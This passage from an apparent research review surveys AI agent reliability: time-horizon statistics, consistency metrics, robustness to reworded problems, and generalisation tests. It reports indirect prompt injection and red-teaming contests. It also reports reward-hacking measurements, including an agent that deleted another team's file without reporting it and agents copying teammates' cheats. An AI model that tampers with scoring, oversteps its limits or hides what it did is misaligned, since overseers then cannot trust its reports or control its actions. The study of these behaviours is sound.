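Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. In every experiment, doubling the number of steps in a task made the models less accurate on the opening steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read in the prompt. Predictions for long tasks based on success rates from short ones are therefore too optimistic.

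Recovering from mistakes, by contrast, lets an agent finish longer tasks. An agent that runs its program, sees a test fail and repairs the bug has made an error without failing the task. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its rate of uncorrected mistakes is 0.1%, and the length of task it finishes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared transcripts of failed runs from an older and a newer model. It found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating whatever had failed. Some of the growth in time horizons probably comes from models correcting more of their mistakes rather than making fewer.

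METR's measurements don't fit a constant failure rate very well. The original paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant rate predicts about three times. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones.

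Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as writing in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. This followed work that fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Taken at face value, they mean that a person or model that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, and that the drop is larger for people.

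Zhao shows that the data don't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and 60% in each hour of a hard one, and half of all tasks are hard, it completes 65% of one-hour tasks, 48.5% of two-hour tasks and about 40% of three-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would calculate a failure rate of 35% in the first hour, 25% in the second and 18% in the third. The rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Even a rate that rises during each task can produce the same average curve.

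Running the same task repeatedly helps show whether an agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unlucky. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of an agent's runs at a task in METR's data had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So among tasks at its 50% horizon, an agent tends to solve some nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance at each.

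Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the length of task at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. If the failure rate were constant and tasks were equally difficult, four runs of a one-hour task would be as likely to fail as one run of a four-hour task, so this horizon would be a quarter of the single-run horizon. If every task were either always or never solved, the two horizons would be equal. Requiring four successes actually shortened the horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, which is between these two cases, so the agents' failures depend partly on chance and partly on which task they are given.

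### METR's horizons at different success rates

If progress were shifting towards reliability, the 80% horizon should grow faster than the 50% horizon, narrowing the gap between them. METR's original paper found no sign of this. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap doesn't narrow in the 2025 figures either. By tdo's numbers, the 50% horizon was 4.6 times as long as the 80% horizon for o3 and 5.5 times as long for GPT-5.

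Horizons have since grown much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Measurement error can't easily explain such fast growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that doubling times barely change under different assumptions about how long tasks take humans, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of two.

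An increase of this size is a large gain in reliability on tasks of any fixed length. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the odds of success rise from one to one to four to one between them. On METR's curve, the odds therefore multiply by four each time a task becomes five times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have odds of about 17 to one on a one-hour task, so it would complete about 94% of such tasks, up from half when its horizon was one hour.

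If agents' 50% time horizon is five times their 80% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reach 50%. They would reach 99% about 22 months after 50% with a constant failure rate, or 28 months after on METR's flatter curve. Nobody has tested these longer waits. METR said in its original paper that it had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so a user who needs 99% or 99.9% has to rely on extrapolation.

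The long horizons also come from tasks that a program can grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an update in which METR included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see some progress in designing evaluations, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends in work that calls for judgement to remain hard to establish.

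### The Princeton study

A time horizon combines ability and consistency in one number. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately. The group is from Princeton and includes Arvind Narayanan, one of the writers who had thought it too early to declare scaling dead in 2024. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to certify that systems are safe, and defined twelve metrics:

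| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
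| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how serious the violations are |

The study counts robustness as one part of reliability. It covers only accidental changes, such as a database returning dates in a new format, and excludes attacks.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. In further tests, the researchers reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats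 that the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, though accuracy went up considerably. The three companies' models had similar scores.

The individual dimensions changed in very different ways. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

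Safety also improved. The best models from each company broke their rules far less often than earlier ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that draws on the study, reports that violations of medium or high severity still occurred on 6% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.7. At either rate, a shop that handled a thousand refunds a day would need a person to check the work.

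In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failing tools and altered formats but had more trouble with rewording, which Rabanser and colleagues found strange. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". The latest models were modestly better with rewording. The researchers caution that their tests covered only a few of the changes an agent meets in practice.

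Consistency barely improved. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, even though the researchers had removed deliberate randomness from the models' settings wherever they could. Agents chose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models can solve a problem in more ways.

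Another possible explanation is the formula for outcome consistency, which scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Suppose an old model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. Its accuracy is 50% and its average consistency is 1. A new model always solves the first five and solves each of the others four times out of five. Its accuracy is 90% and almost everyone would prefer it, but its average consistency is only 0.68.

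As a model improves, it often goes from never solving a task to sometimes solving it, which lowers its consistency, and then to solving it every time, which raises it again. An agent's consistency can therefore stay flat even if the agent has become more dependable on every task it could already do. The metric still measures how predictable an agent's failures are, but not how often the agent succeeds at tasks within its ability.

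The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined the metrics. It is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They had a good reason to leave out safety, since an average can hide rare disasters, but this excludes one of the areas of clearest improvement. Tool failures and format changes make up two thirds of the robustness score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so that part had little room to rise. With other reasonable weights, the same data would show more progress. The researchers acknowledge that their choices are subjective.

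The evidence has other limits. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. If an agent can do 70% of such tasks, its score on a set of 26 can easily be nine points too high or too low. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have given different results. An AI model judged the safety violations. Because they turned down the models' randomness, ordinary users may see less consistency than the researchers did.

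Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that models will become reliable on their own once they are capable enough. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, and developers keep moving on to harder tasks. Two agents can also have the same accuracy while one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks every time, and developers can plan only for the first agent's failures.

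### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less coherent

Alexander Hägele and colleagues, in a study from Anthropic's fellows programme in early 2026, asked which of these two kinds of failure becomes more common as models think for longer. They divided a model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

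A model's incoherence is 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers scatter around the right one with no consistent bias.

The researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on multiple-choice science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often as incoherent or more so. Combining several answers to the same question reduced incoherence, because random errors tend to cancel out.

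These results fit the Princeton finding that more capable models are not always more consistent. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model gets better. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, although the total error has fallen by three quarters. The study does suggest that the remaining failures on long tasks will be harder to foresee. Voting among several runs can help where answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It helps less when an agent has to send a payment or delete a file, because the agent can't take ten different actions and average them.

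### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a known way to grade the result. In the autumn of 2026, companies began to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests and to estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rates were lower than reported if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

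*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a second report published in November, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's internal results, and similar ones that Google had published with its model Gemini 4 Argon, with forecasts that extend METR's trend. He compared their 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts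 the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

Naam concluded that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening. He blames the choice of test tasks. Test designers need tasks that a machine can grade as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real research.

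About a factor of four in the gap comes from comparing a company's own model with the best one available. When Naam matched each company's internal figures to the estimated horizon of the same model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. One criticism he lists is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The matched comparison still leaves a large gap whether or not that is true.

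METR's November update gives some support to another criticism, that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the measured equivalent of Naam's 26.7 hours is between four and a half and seven hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's internal horizon instead of 133 times. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks differ from its old ones, but it suggests that much of the largest ratio comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements.

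Critics also pointed out that METR rates models on tasks that people have completed, whereas researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. For an agent with a half-life of ten hours, this reduces the 80% horizon from a little over three hours to about 53 minutes. If 20% of requests are impossible, an agent can't reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. Even a modest share of impossible requests could therefore explain much of the difference between 12 minutes and several hours.

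The 12-minute figure would be misleading on its own. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a 50% horizon of 37 minutes and complete about 4% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. The 12-minute and 46% figures may be based on slightly different definitions of success, but the gap is large enough to suggest that success at OpenAI depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Agents that complete 79% of one kind of work and 25% of another will fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones.

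The slow growth of the internal horizon is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks than before. If agents get harder work as they improve, their success rate can stay flat even if they would do far better on last year's requests.

These objections shrink the gap without closing it. Naam is right that an agent's success on well-specified tasks is a poor guide to its success on whatever a researcher needs. Epoch AI found much the same when it gave its own work to six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a model can miss that standard for many reasons, such as poor judgement or missing background knowledge, and an agent with these problems will fail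 however consistently it works.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

*AI's Reliability Gap* makes the broadest case that AI progress is shifting from scale to reliability, robustness and generalisation. The essay uses pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. It argues that the ECI reflects peak performance, because none of its benchmarks report pass^k and the index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark. The essay proposes a separate reliability index and lists ten recent benchmarks on which leading models do badly.

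Most of those benchmarks report only the success rate on single attempts, which shows that the tasks are hard but says little about consistency. Two of them give more detail. On a test of customer service at a bank, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of single attempts and had a pass^4 (the rate of success on all four of four attempts) of about 21%. If every task had the same 37% chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.37⁴, or 2%. If the model solved some tasks every time and the others never, pass^4 would be 37%. The actual result is closer to 37%, so the model was consistent on most of what it could do, and its main problem was the many tasks it couldn't do.

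On TaxBench, a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of single attempts and had a pass^5 (the rate of success on all five attempts) of about 29%. The second figure would indicate a severe lack of consistency if it was measured, but someone may have calculated it from the 78% average. It matches 0.78⁵, the lowest value possible with that average, which would require the model to have exactly the same chance of success on every task. That would be surprising, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

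Companies also don't trust agents with long tasks. The essay cites a survey published in early 2026 in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes ten steps 90% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time, so frequent checks make sense even for a fairly dependable agent. The survey covers models that are now about a year old, and companies may be slow to raise the limits on steps when better models arrive.

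The opposing view is that a longer horizon is itself a gain in reliability. If failures come from accumulated errors, an agent can double its horizon only by making errors half as often or repairing more of them. On this view, reliability is not a separate quantity that has failed to improve. This is clearly right for tasks of a fixed length, where success rates have risen greatly, and it explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grew together.

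The time horizon is less convincing as a measure of everything people need from an agent. It can grow because the agent has learned to do new kinds of task, without becoming more consistent at the old ones, and METR's repeated runs suggest that ability accounts for much of the variation. The horizon also leaves out whether an agent knows when it has failed and how much damage it does. The Princeton study found real progress on calibration and safety, so these qualities haven't all lagged. The best-supported claim of a lag is the narrower one that the same agent on the same task still gives different results more often than its accuracy would lead a user to expect, and that two years of releases did little to change this.

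None of the measurements so far show reliability improving faster than general capability. Between 2019 and early 2025, METR's 80% horizon grew at about the same rate as its 50% horizon, and the Princeton reliability scores rose more slowly than accuracy. Many users will not notice the gains that did occur, because they give a more dependable agent longer tasks. A programmer who gave an agent ten-minute jobs in 2025 and gives it day-long ones in 2026 may see it fail just as often.

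## Whether performance holds when conditions change

An agent can give the same result every time in a test and still fail when something about the job changes. The change may be a harmless variation, an unfamiliar working environment or an input designed by an attacker.

Harmless variation changes the wording or details of a problem but not the right decision. A customer of the online shop might write "smashed" instead of "broken", or mention that the kettle was a birthday present. Researchers measure the effect by testing a model on a problem and a variant of it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 such pairs, in which the variant changes names or replaces "$5" with "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original but fails the variant. A strong model can lose many points to such changes and still outscore a weak model that loses none. For this reason, *Seirênes* (2026),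 which trains models to resist distractions, scores some of its tests by the drop in accuracy rather than the remaining accuracy.

In an unfamiliar working environment, the request stays the same but the model works with different tools, files or other agents. For example, the shop might move to a new order system that lets any user mark a refund as checked. Researchers put agents into simulated workplaces and record whether the agents finish the job and whether they follow the rules.

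An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. The usual measure is the share of attacks that succeed, per attempt or within a fixed number of attempts.

A model can do well on random changes and badly against an attacker because random tests measure average performance, while an attack comes closer to testing the worst case. If the refund agent mishandles one phrasing in a thousand, a test with 500 random phrasings has a 61% chance of finding no fault. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding a phrasing that works, and can then use it on every order.

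### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of harmless variation is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which is based on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GSM8K is public, so models may have seen its questions during training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the 5,000 new problems to 25 models.

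They also made a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

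| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it looks, because a model that misunderstands a question will probably get most of its fifty variants wrong, so the variants don't count as independent evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for this when they retested 20 of the open models, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted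 for half of those eight changes. But a test built on 100 questions can easily miss a drop of a few points, so the result doesn't prove that the other twelve models were robust.

The retest didn't cover the problems with irrelevant remarks, on which the four models in the table lost between 19 and 67 points. School problems rarely contain irrelevant information, so it is reasonable to guess that a remark about small kiwis matters. But when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved examples in which the right approach was to ignore the remark, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

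### Newer models on altered problems

By 2026, changing the names and numbers in a maths problem made little difference even to a small commercial model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the variant in 5. Having the model write a program to do the arithmetic didn't help. It then solved only the original in 31 pairs, though the increase from 18 could be due to chance.

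This result is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o's score had barely dropped under the same kind of change in 2024, and the altered problems have been public since then, so newer models may have trained on them. Kutakh also left out the irrelevant remarks that had caused the largest drops.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) gives a better idea of how much memorisation matters. It altered harder mathematics problems but kept the method of solution the same. Most models did slightly worse overall, mainly on problems adapted from a public training set. On those adapted from the test set, most did about as well as before. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because it raises scores on the original problems but not on the altered ones.

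Recent models can also cope with misleading material. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions that had been altered, for example by adding an error. GPT-5.2 scored 98% to 99% with or without the alterations, and Gemini 3 Flash found a mistake and corrected it. The older GPT-4o mini's score fell from 100% to 96% on one kind of alteration. This is indirect evidence that newer models would do better on the kiwi problem, since both tests require a model to reject something in the prompt.

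Models still differ widely when the changes are much stranger. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME competition problems, such as reversing the order of words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained the rule wherever the model needed one, so a person could recover the problem with pen and paper. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The scores of the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B fell by 47% and 53%, although both had done well on the original problems.

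Part of the reason is that models process text as tokens instead of letters. Text that runs down one column and up the next breaks words into fragments that rarely appear together in training data. Gemini scored 99% on AIME 2024 problems when the text zigzagged horizontally and 65% when it zigzagged vertically. The test shows that two models with similar scores on a standard benchmark can differ greatly in robustness, but it exaggerates the trouble open models would have in ordinary use, because few users write like this.

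Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost all of it because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. If so, a defence against attackers made the model fail when the text was changed in harmless ways. A shop using such an agent would be safer from fraud but might turn away customers who write in an unusual way.

Some tests that seem to measure robustness measure difficulty instead. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, and scores fell by an average of 21.73%, with declines even for GPT-5. People would also do worse on harder problems. The percentages can also mislead, because they are relative to the original score. One small model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 16.67% to 3.33%, or from five correct answers to one, which counts as an 80% drop.

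### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that reads emails, documents or web pages may encounter instructions that strangers have written for it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of tokens, so it has to distinguish the parts it should follow from those it shouldn't. In a direct attack, the attacker is the person talking to the model.

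Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures from October tests in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If attacks succeed independently at these rates, there is a 95% chance that at least one of a hundred indirect attacks will succeed, compared with 1% for a hundred direct attacks.

A company's own test depends on the attacks it chose, so competitions that pay outsiders to find new ones are a useful check. The security company Gray Swan runs the largest such competitions with published results for 2026. Its *Latest News* describes one on hidden instructions, reported in March, in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. In October the company relaunched its contest for agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security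 company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for 24 models from a competition held in the second half of November. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). The company's competitions collect both direct attacks and hidden instructions, so these rates may cover both. If attempts were independent, an attacker making a hundred of them would have a 26% chance of at least one success against Terra and would be practically certain of one against Nemotron. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so persistence is more effective than this calculation implies.

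Models have improved against known attacks. In July OpenAI wrote that its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the company's response, which was to train an AI system to attack other models. The system learns through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, and OpenAI uses the weaknesses it finds to make new models more robust.

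It is much harder to say how fast resistance to new attacks has improved. The March and November competitions had different attackers, models and goals, so their success rates don't form a trend. A fair comparison would need equally skilled people to spend equal time attacking successive models. Rerunning an old set of attacks isn't enough, because developers train their models against attacks once they know about them.

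### Agents that cheat at their tasks

An agent can go wrong in an unfamiliar environment even without an attacker. It may take a shortcut that earns it credit for a job it hasn't done, which is called reward hacking. Gray Swan's tracker, launched at the start of December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of every variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

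| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
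| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI companies.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little because the confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example). The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens, since an agent can score 4% by always cheating in just one scenario or by cheating occasionally in all 25.

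Low scores also don't mean a developer has solved the problem in general. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those were earlier models on different tasks, so the results are compatible with the low rates in December.

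An agent's surroundings can also change its behaviour drastically. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

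The habit carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for those without one. A cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how often agents in a large team will cheat.

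### Targeted training or general capability

General capability could explain some of the differences in Gray Swan's table, because an agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. Suppose two agents each cheat in half of the runs where they get stuck. If one gets stuck in 2% of runs and the other in 80%, their cheating rates are 1% and 40%, although they are equally inclined to cheat when stuck. But a more capable agent is also better at finding loopholes, which could raise its cheating rate.

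Differences in training seem to explain the cheating rates in the table better than differences in capability. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheats about as rarely as its flagship, Astra, and apparently less often than Claude Fable 5.2, which leads some capability rankings. The rate also fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The models rank differently on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, where Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest. If one general ability produced both kinds of robustness, the same models should lead on both.

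However, a difference in training doesn't necessarily mean that a developer tried to prevent cheating. In reasoning training, a solution that exploits a flaw in the verifier earns the same score as a legitimate one, so a developer with poorly designed verifiers accidentally teaches its models to cheat. A developer that writes better verifiers to make its models more capable would also reduce cheating. More reasoning training could therefore reduce or increase cheating, depending on how good the verifiers are.

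The most direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the measures against cheating, changing nothing else. If the cheating rate barely differed, the measures would deserve little credit. Developers could run this experiment now. Outsiders can't, but they could compare cheating rates with the ECI among models from one developer, or give each model tasks matched to its ability, so that every model can complete its tasks honestly equally often. If the models still cheated at different rates on those tasks, the reason could not be that some get stuck more often. Outsiders could also test agents in types of environments that developers are unlikely to have trained on. Narrow training against familiar cheats should help much less there than a general tendency to do the job properly.

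So far, models seem to have become more robust to harmless variation mostly as they have become more capable in general, including through reasoning training. Irrelevant remarks reduced GPT-4o's accuracy far less than that of small models, and reduced o1-preview's even less. But size alone isn't enough. When Golikov and colleagues gave open models several unaltered problems in one prompt, accuracy on the last problem fell for every model from 7 to 120 billion parameters.

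Resistance to attackers depends more on dedicated work. An automated attacker like GPT-Red uses compute to generate new attacks to train against, so robustness may improve both because developers aim for it and because they use more compute for it. Neither capability nor training has yet made agents behave dependably well in unfamiliar environments. Agents in the Princeton study coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but those in Vaid's study stopped following the rules when a teammate did.

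## Whether models can solve new types of problem

A robust agent keeps doing a familiar job when its surroundings change. Generalisation concerns new jobs, which can be new to different degrees. The refund agent's first claim for a broken toaster is a new instance of a known type of problem. A customer who paid partly by gift card and partly in a foreign currency is a new combination if the agent has handled each complication separately. A problem is of a new type if the agent can't solve it with any combination of its existing methods and has to work out another.

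The line between a new combination and a new type is blurry, because anyone can describe a new method as a combination of old steps if the steps are small enough. Combining known methods can also be hard. An agent that knows 100 methods has 10 billion possible five-step sequences to choose from, and finding one that works may take insight.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the best-known tests of generalisation, uses a practical rule to tell types of problem apart. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), two test games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

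### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying unlimited training data or building knowledge into a system. ARC Prize quotes his alternative, which defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Suppose two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

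Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) uses small visual puzzles to test whether models can solve new types of problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses one puzzle, labelled a85d4709. Each input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in every row, and the output fills each row with a single colour.

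| Demonstration | Position of the grey cell (top, middle, bottom row) | Colour of the output rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| 2 | right, right, right | green, green, green |
| 3 | left, middle, left | red, yellow, red |
| 4 | middle, right, middle | yellow, green, yellow |

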